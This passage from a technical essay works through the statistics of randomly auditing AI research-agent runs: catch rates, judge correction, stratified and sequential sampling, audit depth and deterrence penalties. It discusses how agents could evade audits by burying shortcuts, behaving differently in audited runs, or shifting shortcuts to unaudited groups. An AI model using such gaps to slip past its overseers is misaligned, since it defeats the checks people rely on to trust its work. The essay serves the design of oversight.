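At a catch rate of 0.6, the bound from 100 clean audits rises to 5%. If the experts work a little faster, complete 113 audits in their 200 hours and catch 47% of flaws, a clean result puts the flaw rate below 3/(113 × 0.47) = 5.6%, or 56 runs in 1,000. Ignoring missed flaws would give a bound of 2.7%. The catch rate has to be estimated separately, for example from experiments in which researchers plant flaws for auditors to find, and any error in it makes the bound wrong too. If the true catch rate were 0.3, the same 113 clean audits would allow a flaw rate of 8.8%. They would give no bound for a kind of flaw that experts never recognise.

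The 95% refers to how often the method gives a bound that holds. The probability that the flaw rate is below a particular bound also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the audits, so it may not be 95%.

False alarms make a clean result rare. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, experts who audit 100 sound runs will condemn at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Vets have the same problem when they test animals for disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof of freedom from infection would require a perfect test on every animal. In practice, vets can use a method by Cameron and Baldock that sets a cut-off above zero for the number of positive tests, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes.

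The developer could set the cut-off at five. If 10% of runs were flawed, auditors checking 100 runs would judge five or fewer flawed only about 4% of the time, so from a count that low the developer could conclude that the flaw rate is below 10%. That bound is twice the one for a clean result without false alarms. A second expert could close much of that gap by spending ten hours re-examining the five runs judged flawed.

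### Why rare flaws defeat small samples

If a flaw is ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as many clean audits to rule it out with the same confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the numbers for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. If 1% of prompts produce harmful outputs, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding none below 5%. At 0.1% it needs 2,995 prompts, and at 0.01% it needs 29,956. One widely used test, which has 520 prompts, would find no harmful outputs 59% of the time if the model produced them on one prompt in 1,000.

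Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should move someone who is undecided between two rates. In the notation used here, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate $r_1$ against the lower rate $r_0$ by

$$\left(\frac{1-r_1c}{1-r_0c}\right)^n$$

If a developer thinks flaw rates of 10% and 5% are equally likely, 100 clean audits with a catch rate of 0.6 lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 4%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same audits lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 43%.

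To show that fewer than ten of the 1,000 runs are flawed, the developer would need about 430 clean audits, which would take 860 hours. Even auditing every run once wouldn't be enough to show that fewer than three are flawed, because the experts would miss all three flawed runs 6% of the time (0.4³). The developer would need deeper or repeated audits to raise the catch rate. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for a single disastrous run, and it is also a poor way to deter one.

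Auditors can pool results over time. Five hundred clean audits over five months put the agents' general flaw rate below 1%, provided the rate stayed the same throughout. A new model or a new kind of task breaks that condition.

Drawing runs in groups also weakens the evidence. Runs in the same project share code and data, so a flaw in one makes a flaw in the others more likely. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of audits by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. If experts audit ten whole projects of ten runs each and ρ = 0.1, the 100 audits count as about 53 independent audits, and the bound after a clean result rises from 5% to about 9.5%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough approximation. Drawing single runs from the whole batch avoids the problem for that batch, though related flaws still make next month's rate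 harder to predict.

### Using audits to correct an AI judge

An AI judge can grade all 1,000 runs, and a random audit can measure its mistakes. Suppose the judge flags 80 runs, or 8%. Experts then audit 100 runs chosen at random, nine of which the judge had flagged. They confirm seven of those nine and flag six more that the judge had passed. The experts have therefore flagged 13 of the 100 runs, four percentage points more than the judge did. Adding those four points to the judge's 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

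In symbols, with $J_i$ = 1 if the judge flags run *i*, $E_i$ = 1 if an expert condemns it (or would), and *A* the set of audited runs,

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in A}(E_i-J_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average over all runs. The second estimates how far that average is from the one experts would give. Because the sample is random, the second term is right on average however bad the judge is, so the judge's errors cancel on average.

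A better judge makes the estimate more precise. The 13 condemned runs alone would give an estimate of 13% with a standard error (the typical distance from the truth) of 3.2 points. The correction reduces that to 2.7 points, about as much as 38 more audits would. A judge that flagged runs at random would only add noise, so in practice statisticians give a weak judge less weight. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites the result that, under the best weighting, each audit counts for as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) audits without a judge, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Each audit counts for 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, roughly that of the example, and for more than five at 0.9.

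*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports tests of its method with deliberately corrupted judges. One test shifted every judge's scores upward, and another reversed what all the judges responded to on the same 8% or so of the items. The statistical guarantees held in both tests, and the method still needed fewer human labels than competing methods. In separate tests, where people audited 5%, 10% or 15% of the items, the relative reduction in human labels was largest at 5%.

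The 12% is still only the share of runs that experts would condemn. Choi and colleagues correct for human error too, and in the notation used here their formula becomes

$$r=\frac{x-f}{c-f}$$

where *x* is the share condemned. With *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, 12% becomes 12.7%, since missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancel. At lower rates they don't. If experts condemned 6% of runs, the corrected flaw rate would be about 2%.

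### Why old measurements of the judge go wrong

In simulations, fresh random audits of each agent's own work corrected the judge's scores far more accurately than error rates measured once on a labelled set of runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared the two methods on four agents, repeating the simulations 250 times. With random audits, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate about 94% to 95% of the time. The one-off correction was wrong by as much as 24.5 points for one agent and never ranked the four correctly. Its intervals contained the true success rate less than 2% of the time.

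The one-off correction fails because a judge's accuracy depends on what it reads, and agents produce different kinds of work. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts and only 18% to 48% among the longest. They didn't rerun that analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. But research runs are long and varied, so a developer should expect similar variation in a judge's accuracy.

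Measuring the judge separately for each kind of work helps, but it requires many labels. In a second simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 kinds by length, task family and use of tools. With 600 labelled attempts for measuring the judge, the average error was 18.8 points, and with 4,800 it was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the attempts they wanted to evaluate gave an error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. They don't report how many attempts that 12% came to, so we can't tell which approach uses fewer labels. The data were also partly synthetic, but the bias is derived mathematically and doesn't depend on these simulations.

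Li found the same problem with real coding agents. The study compared 20 pairs of successive versions on 250 programming tasks whose outcomes were already known from software tests. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad work, so a difference of 0.5 doubles the effect of any change in the judge's behaviour between versions. The judges also accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable agents. A developer that upgrades its agents therefore needs new audits, even if the judge stays the same.

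Using a judge may also reduce the number of audits needed only slightly. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves little difference for a judge to detect. With 80 audited tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's confidence interval for the difference between versions by 5%, about as much as nine more audits would.

Choi and colleagues studied when measuring a judge's error rates takes fewer human labels than auditing answers directly. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Measuring the judge would have taken fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. One judge was right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct auditing. Overall accuracy is misleading when most work is sound, because a judge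 that never flags anything is right 90% of the time if 10% of runs are flawed.

### Auditing some runs more often than others

So far every run has had the same chance of an audit. The developer may want to audit a larger share of the runs the judge flags, and can do so without biasing the estimate if it records each run's audit probability. Suppose the experts audit 40 of the 80 flagged runs and 60 of the 920 others, choosing at random within each group. They find 28 flawed runs among the flagged ones and three among the others. A plain count gives 31 in 100, which is far too high because the experts audited half the flagged runs but only 6.5% of the others.

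The remedy is to divide each flaw by the audit probability of the run in which the experts found it. The 28 flaws stand for 28/0.5 = 56 flawed runs, and the three stand for 3/0.065, or about 46. The estimate is 102 flawed runs, or 10.2%. The judge correction takes the same weights:

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i+\frac{R_i}{p_i}(E_i-J_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the audit probability of run *i*, and $R_i$ is 1 if the experts audit it and 0 otherwise. Ameur and colleagues use this form but replace $J_i$ with a prediction fitted to the audit data.

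Every run must have some chance of being audited. If the experts had looked only at flagged runs, they could never have learned of the 46 flawed runs among the unflagged ones. Very small audit probabilities also make the estimate unstable. Each flaw found among the unflagged runs stands for about 15, so finding one more or one fewer changes the overall estimate by 1.5 points. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum audit probability for every run.

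Dividing runs into groups and sampling each one separately is called stratified sampling. Leaving aside how targeting changes an agent's incentives, its value for estimation depends on how the auditor divides the audits among the groups. Equal allocation gives each group the same number, and proportional allocation follows the groups' sizes. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more audits to groups that are large and hard to predict:

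$$n_j\propto N_j\sqrt{r_j(1-r_j)}$$

where group *j* has $N_j$ runs and a flaw rate $r_j$. The square root is largest at a flaw rate of 50%, since a group that is almost all sound or almost all flawed needs few audits to pin down. The next table assumes flaw rates of 70% among the 80 flagged runs and 5% among the other 920.

| Allocation | Flagged runs audited | Other runs audited | Standard error |
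|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | about 8 | about 92 | 2.9 points |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 2.8 points |
| The example above | 40 | 60 | 2.5 points |
| Proportional | 8 | 92 | 2.3 points |
| Neyman | 16 | 84 | 2.2 points |

Equal allocation puts half the audits on 8% of the runs and is barely more accurate than ignoring the groups. Choi and colleagues found a worse case in real data. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam-style questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error was 4.56 points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did worse than that because most answers fell into a few confidence bands and it took too few answers from them. Grouping by stated confidence can reduce the error even when the confidence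 is inaccurate, as long as it separates answers with different error rates.

Those Neyman figures are a best case because they assume the auditor already knows each group's flaw rate. Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten audits per group to guide the rest. For a developer with 1,000 runs, the pilot is probably not worth the effort. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, a two-stage scheme of this kind was no better than uniform auditing when there were 20,000 attempts, and only about 5% more efficient when there were 500,000. Proportional allocation gets most of the benefit and requires only the size of each group.

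### Bounds that hold while audits accumulate

A developer will want to look at the results before all the audits are finished, and perhaps stop once they seem clear. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid for this, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, and an auditor who stops at a striking result is more likely to stop at a wrong one. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 sequences of up to 3,000 attempts and recalculated the interval after every attempt. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the sequences.

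The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true flaw rate. One can be built from imaginary bets. To test a flaw rate of 10%, assuming audits miss nothing, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after each sound run and by 0.1 after each flawed one. If the flaw rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bets gain nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If it does, the developer can reject the 10% rate and stop.

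Thirty-two clean audits in a row are enough to reach that level. A single calculation planned in advance would need 29, so being able to stop at any time requires three more audits in this case. One flawed run cuts the stake to a tenth of its value, and recovering the loss takes about 24 more clean audits.

Ameur and colleagues run such bets for every possible rate, in both directions, and include the judge's scores and the audit probabilities. Their sequence of intervals contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of the simulations, but the intervals were wider. The auditor may change the audit rate, as long as they set each run's probability before seeing its verdict. The guarantee requires one unchanged agent and independently drawn tasks. The method therefore suits a developer who tracks a single model over months better than one who wants the exact count in a small finished batch.

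### How too few audits can create more work

Audits take hours from the same experts who review doubtful cases. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) shows that cutting audits can increase the total hours needed. In the study, a model scores online payments for fraud. The system may approve a group of low-scoring payments automatically only when random audits show that less than 2% of them are fraudulent. Until then, people review the whole group.

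Deng simulated this on about 334,000 payments, with audit results arriving three days late. Counting audits, people reviewed 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, the audits gave too little evidence to approve as many payments automatically as at 10%, and the extra manual review took more time than having fewer audits saved. Above 10%, the audits became the main burden. On two smaller datasets, of card and Bitcoin transactions, people reviewed nearly everything when the audit rate was low. The best rate differed between datasets. Deng simulated the audits from known outcomes, so the study doesn't show how real reviewers would behave.

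A developer that wanted to use unaudited results only once their flaw rate was below 2% would face the same trade-off. With a catch rate of 0.6, it would need 249 clean audits. At 100 audits a month, it would reach that number in the middle of the third month, and all the results would have to wait until then.

By then the first audits would be old. Deng's method adds an allowance for how much the error rate may have risen since each audit. An allowance of 0.05 percentage points a day reduced the share of payments handled automatically from 84% to 5%. No amount of old audit data can show how large the allowance should be, because the data contain nothing about what changed after the audits.

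### When audited runs differ from the rest

All these estimates assume that audited runs are like the others. Suppose instead that the agent behaves differently in the runs that experts will audit. Let *a* be the flaw rate in audited runs and *u* the rate in unaudited ones. The flaw rate over all runs is then

$$r=pa+(1-p)u$$

The audits estimate *a*. Subtracting it from both sides gives the error:

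$$r-a=(1-p)(u-a)$$

If each run has a 10% chance of being audited, and 2% of audited runs and 12% of unaudited runs have flaws, the true flaw rate is 11%. The estimate from the audits would be 2%, nine points too low. Doubling the number of audits would still leave an error of eight points, and the confidence interval would narrow around 2%.

The judge grades every run, so its flags provide a partial check on the draw. If it flags unaudited runs much more often than audited ones, something is wrong with the draw. But with 100 audited runs and a typical flag rate of 8%, chance alone often produces a gap of several percentage points, so only a gap of about six points or more would stand out. The check also misses differences in flaws that the judge can't detect.

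Experts can cause the same bias on their own. If they draw 100 runs and skip the ten that look most tedious, the 90 they finish are no longer a random sample. If all ten skipped runs are flawed, the share of flawed runs among the 100 is up to ten percentage points higher than among the 90. The developer should therefore have the experts audit every run drawn, or at least report the skipped ones as unknown.

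If the developer draws the sample only after all the runs have ended, which also helps deterrence, *a* and *u* differ only by chance. The developer must also prevent anyone from editing the traces after the draw. Suppose 10% of all runs are flawed, and someone tidies the selected traces, which lowers the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.2. Ignoring false alarms, the experts would then judge 2% of the audited runs flawed, and a developer who still assumed a catch rate of 0.6 would estimate a flaw rate of 3.3%. So the developer should let each run end, seal its trace by storing a copy that nobody can alter, and only then draw the runs to audit.

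## Theory: dividing expert hours between more audits and deeper audits

After the developer has sealed the 1,000 traces, the experts can spend their 200 hours on many quick audits, which cover more runs, or on a few thorough ones, which miss fewer flaws in each run.

Every audit starts with work that finds nothing, such as reading the task, opening the logs and learning how the code fits together. Let *s* be this set-up time. In this section *h* counts only the hours after set-up, when the expert is looking for flaws. With *H* expert hours and *N* runs, the experts can audit *H*/(*s* + *h*) runs, so the detection probability is

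$$q=\frac{H\,c(h)}{N\,(s+h)}$$

### Why set-up time creates a best depth

The first case has no set-up time and a catch rate of *c*(*h*) = 1 − exp(−*h*/2). This curve describes an expert who is equally likely to find a remaining flaw at any moment and needs two hours on average to find it. The expert catches 39% of flaws in the first hour, another 24% in the second and another 14% in the third. An hour on a fresh run therefore always yields more than a further hour on a run already examined, so the best plan is to spread the hours as thinly as possible. Twelve minutes on each of the 1,000 runs would give a detection probability of 9.5%, against 6.3% for two hours on each of 100 runs.

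If each audit takes half an hour to set up, opening all 1,000 traces would take 500 hours before anyone looked for a flaw, and only 200 hours are available. The table shows other ways to use those 200 hours. The last column applies the deterrence condition, which requires a penalty of at least (1 − *q*)/*q* times the gain from a shortcut.

| Hours after set-up | Audits | Catch rate | Detection probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
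|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 267 | 0.12 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.22 | 4.4% | 22 |
| 1.27 | 113 | 0.47 | 5.3% | 18 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.63 | 5.1% | 19 |
| 4 | 44 | 0.86 | 3.8% | 25 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.98 | 2.3% | 42 |

The best depth is about 1.27 hours, or an hour and a quarter. At 15 minutes, experts spend two-thirds of their time on set-up. At four hours, they spend most of it searching runs in which they would already have found the flaw. To find the best depth in general, set the derivative of *q* to zero:

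$$c'(h)=\frac{c(h)}{s+h}$$

The left side is how much a little more time on this run would add to the catch rate. The right side is the average catch per hour over the whole audit, including set-up. The expert should move on when the left side falls to the value of the right side.

The peak is fairly flat. Any depth between 45 minutes and two hours gives a detection probability of at least 5%, so a developer who knows the curve only roughly loses little. The best depth also changes slowly with set-up time *s*. For this curve it is roughly the square root of 4*s*, so quadrupling the set-up time only about doubles the best depth.

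Shortening the set-up helps more than fine-tuning the depth. If software organised each trace so that set-up took 15 minutes instead of 30, the best audit would last 55 minutes after set-up, the experts could do 170 audits, and the detection probability would rise to 6.3%. The required penalty would fall from 18 to 15 times the gain.

Experts can also share set-up time by auditing several runs from one project. If they draw whole groups of five runs and spend half an hour learning the common code, set-up takes six minutes per run. The best depth is then 36 minutes, and the detection probability is 7.4%. Estimation benefits less, because runs from one project tend to share flaws. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a much larger unit. Auditors would pick a whole contribution, which might contain hundreds of agent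 runs, and question the people responsible for it without AI help. Each meeting would cover many runs, but it would test whether the people understand the work, and a flaw in a single run could easily go unmentioned.

False alarms favour slightly deeper audits, because each extra audit adds a risk of punishing an honest agent. With a false-alarm rate of 5% at every depth, the best depth rises from 1.27 hours to about 1.45, and the required penalty rises from 18 to 20 times the gain. If experts raise more false alarms when hurried, which seems likely, the best depth is greater still.

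### When a flaw takes hours to appear

These results depend on the shape of the catch-rate curve. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* uses the same exponential form for a worker who decides how hard to check an AI's output, and bases its diminishing returns on research into visual search and the trade-off between speed and accuracy. It also assumes that each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Measuring that burden in expert hours flattens the curve further and favours shorter audits. If *e* units of effort take *e* + *e*²/2 hours, the best audit in the running example lasts 58 minutes after set-up, and the detection probability falls to 4.1%.

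Some flaws can't be detected in the first few hours of an audit. An expert who suspects that a baseline was badly tuned may have to rebuild the environment and retrain the baseline before seeing anything wrong. Suppose the first four hours of an audit reveal nothing, and the catch rate then rises along the curve used above. The four hours act like extra set-up time. The best audit lasts 7.1 hours after set-up, the experts can do 26 of them, and they catch 79% of the flawed runs they open. The detection probability is 2.1%, so the penalty must be 47 times the gain. The 113 shorter audits that were best before would catch none of these flaws, so no penalty would make them a deterrent.

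The curve can also start slowly without being flat. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* tries the form 1 − exp(−α*s*²), where *s* is the worker's effort and α their skill at checking. The first minutes of checking achieve almost nothing, so as skill improves, the worker's best effort jumps from zero to a substantial level. Under a fixed budget, it can likewise be better to audit some runs in depth and skip the rest. With a catch rate of 1 − exp(−*h*²/16) and no set-up time, spending twelve minutes on every run gives a detection probability of 0.25%. Spending four and a half hours on each of 45 runs drawn at random gives 3.2%, about thirteen times as much.

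Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) prove the general result for an inspector who divides a fixed effort between two parties in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*. They had in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If the chance of detection is a convex function of effort, so that each further hour adds more than the last, the inspector should choose one party at random and spend all the effort on it. If the function is concave, so that each further hour adds less, the inspector should split the effort between them.

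With two runs and four expert hours, the better split depends on how the chance of catching a flaw grows with *h*, the hours spent on a run. Suppose that chance is *h*²/16, a convex function that reaches 100% at four hours. Spending two hours on each run catches a flaw 25% of the time, while spending all four on one run chosen by a coin toss catches it 50% of the time. Now suppose the chance is √*h*/2, a concave function that also reaches 100% at four hours. Two hours on each run then catches a flaw 71% of the time, and the coin toss still gives 50%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) reports that Hohzaki later extended the model to any number of parties, each with several sites to inspect.

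Set-up time makes the catch rate partly convex in total hours, even when the search itself has diminishing returns. The rate stays at zero for the first half-hour, then rises quickly before levelling off. Spreading 200 hours over all 1,000 runs would give each audit 12 minutes, which is too short to catch anything. Random selection lets the developer give some runs enough time to get past set-up, while every run still faces the same chance of detection. Requiring some expert attention for every run would waste expert time here, and Avenhaus and Kilgour likewise find that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can waste much of it.

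*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports timed audits in which people tried to tell sabotaged research from honest research. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing, their score rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90. This gain is too uncertain to show the shape of the curve relating detection to audit time for real research.

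### When even the best depth deters nobody

With a penalty of nine times the gain, deterrence needs a detection probability of 10%, but the best audit depth gives only 5.3%. The developer could then concentrate the audits on part of the batch. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, give the example of taxpayers who each gain $100 from a false deduction and face a $1,000 penalty. If the tax office can audit 6% of them, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12% of people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half is $120, so they stop cheating, while the other half continue.

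In the running example, the developer would announce that all 113 audits will fall within a group of about 530 runs. Each run in the group would have a 21% chance of an audit, and a shortcut in it would have a 10% chance of detection, just enough for deterrence. Shortcuts in the other 470 runs would continue, but the uniform scheme wasn't deterring those either.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) develops the same idea with an example in which police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half the citizens never commit crimes, and the other half commit them unless they are certain to be caught. Checking 50 citizens at random leaves 50 offenders. If half the citizens have brown eyes, half have blue eyes, and eye colour is unrelated to criminality, checking everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes leaves 25. Both papers prove that the best policy never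 needs more than two levels of enforcement, however much people's gains from crime vary.

The method works only if agents know which group they are in, because an unannounced concentration of audits looks the same to them as a uniform rate. They must also be unable to move their shortcuts into the unaudited group, which is hard to guarantee when one project has runs in both. Lando and Shavell add that focusing loses its advantage if the authority can hire more staff at a constant cost, since a rate worth paying for in one group is then worth paying for in every group. This objection matters less here because experts who can judge frontier research are scarce. But the developer would learn nothing from the audits about the 470 exempt runs, and would have to keep some audits there to estimate the overall flaw rate as well.

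### Light checks for many runs, full examinations for a few

Runs contain different kinds of flaw, and one depth of audit may not suit them all. Suppose a plain shortcut, such as reporting a number that doesn't appear in the logs, gains the agent 1 unit. A buried shortcut, such as a subtly unfair comparison, gains only 0.3 because the agent has to work to disguise it. A light check takes six minutes with no set-up, and catches half of plain shortcuts and no buried ones. A full examination takes five hours, including set-up, and catches 90% of both. The same fixed penalty has to deter both kinds.

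| Plan for 200 hours | Light checks | Full examinations | Detection, plain | Detection, buried | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full examinations only | 0 | 40 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 27 |
| Light check of every run | 1,000 | 20 | 51% | 1.8% | 16 |
| Light check of some runs | 150 | 37 | 10.5% | 3.3% | 9 |

If experts do only full examinations, they waste effort on plain shortcuts they could have caught in minutes, and the penalty has to be large enough to offset the larger gain from those shortcuts. Checking every run lightly makes plain shortcuts far riskier than necessary and halves the number of full examinations, which protect against buried shortcuts. In the third plan, experts spend only 15 hours on light checks, and the penalty needed is a third of what it is with full examinations alone.

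If disguising a shortcut did not reduce the agent's gain, the agent would gain 1 from either kind of shortcut and would always choose the buried kind. The best plan would then be 40 full examinations and no light checks. A developer who used only light checks would do worst, since agents could bury their shortcuts without risk. In all three plans, software should draw the runs for full examination independently of what the light checks find, because a well-disguised shortcut passes those checks.

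For estimation, light checks can play the part that the AI judge played in the previous section, with full examinations of a random few runs to correct them. Unlike the judge, light checks take expert hours, so the developer has to decide how many of each to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best rate for any pair of cheap and expensive ratings. If *V* is the variance of the expensive verdicts, *D* the mean squared difference between cheap and expensive verdicts, and $t_L$ and $t_F$ the hours for a light check and a full examination, the share of lightly checked runs to examine in full is

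$$\pi=\sqrt{\frac{t_L}{t_F}\cdot\frac{D}{V-D}}$$

Suppose a full examination takes four hours in all and finds a serious flaw in 10% of runs, so that *V* = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a six-minute light check disagrees with the full verdict on 4% of runs, *D* is 0.04 and π is 14%. With 200 hours, the experts can check 300 runs lightly and examine about 42 of them in full. The estimated flaw rate has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 if they spend all their time on 50 full examinations. They would need 81 full examinations to match the precision of the mixed design.

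The light check has to be accurate enough to justify the time it takes. The formula applies only when *D* is less than the product of $t_F/(t_F+t_L)$ and *V*, which is 0.088 here. A light check that passed every run would disagree with the full verdict on 10% of runs, giving *D* = 0.10, so Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule would be to drop it and examine every sampled run in full. They also derived a version in which the rate varies with how wrong the light check is likely to be, and found it most useful when some cases are much harder than others. That version needs estimates of the light check's errors, which a developer won't have at the start.

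### How deep to check when estimating

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, directly tested the choice between more items and deeper checks in computer-aided design. Language models wrote programs that build three-dimensional parts, such as a flange plate or a pipe clamp. An automated judge then changed the dimensions to check whether each part was still built correctly, using 16 changes fixed in advance for each type of part. The aim was to estimate how often a model's programs fail, averaged over tasks, programs and changes.

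An estimate of that average can be wrong for three reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, a model's programs for one task differ in quality, and one program passes some checks and fails others. With *T* tasks, *G* programs per task and *k* of the *M* possible checks on each program, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{TG}+\frac{1}{TG}\left(\frac1k-\frac1M\right)\sigma_E^2$$

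The three σ² terms measure variation between tasks, between programs for the same task, and between checks on the same program. Deeper checking reduces only the last term, which disappears when *k* = *M*. The first two terms shrink only with more tasks or more programs.

Five models each wrote five programs for each of 72 tasks, and the judge ran all 16 checks on every program, giving 28,800 results. Yang and colleagues used a third of the tasks to measure the three variances. On the other 48, they worked out how accurate an evaluator would have been with a budget equal to 1,024 checks, which also had to cover new tasks and new programs. For each depth, they used the first set of tasks to choose the number of programs per task, then included as many tasks as the budget allowed. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated from their mean squared errors.

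| Model | Cost of a program, in checks | Error, 4 checks | Error, 8 checks | Error, 16 checks | Change in squared error, 4 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.27 | +69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.72 | −1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 2.65 | 2.53 | 2.23 | −29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 3.55 | 2.75 | 2.29 | −58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 4.84 | 3.61 | 2.87 | −65% |

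For GPT-4.1 mini, checking every program completely made the estimate worse. The budget covered 184 programs at four checks each but only 48 at sixteen. The number of tasks barely changed, so the estimate got worse because each task had one program instead of four. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a program used as much of the budget as 16 checks. Going from four checks to sixteen therefore raised the budget used per task by only about half, from 22 units to 34, and reduced the number of tasks from 46 to 30. Results within a single program also varied about three times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for GPT-4.1 mini, so each extra check was more informative.

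The cost of writing a program has the same effect here as set-up time has in an audit. With one program per task, Yang and colleagues' approximate formula for the best depth is

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_G^2-\sigma_E^2/M}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{check}}}}$$

where $C_{\text{new}}$ is the cost of a new task and its program, and $C_{\text{check}}$ the cost of one check. As with deterrence, the best depth grows with the square root of the set-up cost. It also grows when checks on the same program give more varied results, and shrinks when programs and tasks differ more from one another.

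In nine of ten comparisons, the variances and costs correctly predicted whether deeper checking would help. Yang and colleagues had fixed the comparisons in advance, from four checks to eight and from eight to sixteen for each model. The one wrong prediction was for GPT-5.5 from four checks to eight, where the error hardly changed. After new measurements on a second set of 48 tasks, which involved other kinds of part, all ten predictions were right.

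Knowing the direction didn't lead to a better plan on average. In the main set of tasks, running all 16 checks on every program gave a lower average error across the five models than choosing the depth separately for each model. Full measurement also took two to six times as much expert time as the evaluation, and a smaller version took 28% to 77% as much. In the second set of tasks, the best fixed depth was ten checks. A developer with 200 hours a month would probably do better to pick a sensible depth and adjust it as audit results accumulate than to spend several months' hours finding the ideal one.

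These checks were automatic and concerned design programs, not research. Two experts who reviewed 800 of the results found that the judge missed few failures overall, though it put Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate 3.7 points too low. A computer can also apply 16 checks without getting tired or using what it finds in one to guide the next, whereas an expert auditing a research run follows up on whatever looks odd. The variance formula applies to research audits more readily than the numbers do. If a developer wants to know what share of the claims in its agents' reports are false, and false claims are concentrated in a few bad runs, experts should check a few claims in many runs. If most runs mix true and false claims and take a long time to set up for auditing, experts should check more claims in each.

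Estimating the share of runs with a serious flaw is a slightly different problem, because an audit that stops early can miss the flaw. If the developer knows the catch rate, it can divide the share of runs caught by *c*. Ignoring false alarms and treating the batch as large, the variance of the result is

$$\frac{r\,(1-rc)\,(s+h)}{H\,c}$$

When the flaw rate *r* is low, this is smallest where *c*/(*s* + *h*) is largest, which is the same condition as for deterrence. At a flaw rate of 10%, the best depth is about 1.3 hours, almost the same as before.

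The two goals call for different audit depths when the developer misjudges the catch rate. Suppose it uses the curve above, but experts need almost three hours on average to find a flaw instead of two. With a true flaw rate of 10%, audits of 1.27 hours would lead to an average estimate of 7.6%, and audits of four hours to one of 8.7%. Deeper audits are less biased because the more flaws experts catch, the less the estimate has to be corrected for missed ones. In a single month, chance causes more error than this bias, and the shorter audits still have the smaller typical error, 4.4 percentage points against 4.8. Over a year, chance errors shrink but the bias remains, so the typical error is 2.6 points for the shorter audits and 1.8 for the deeper ones. A developer tracking a stable flaw rate over many months should therefore audit more deeply than one that only wants to deter shortcuts.

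### Certifying one important run

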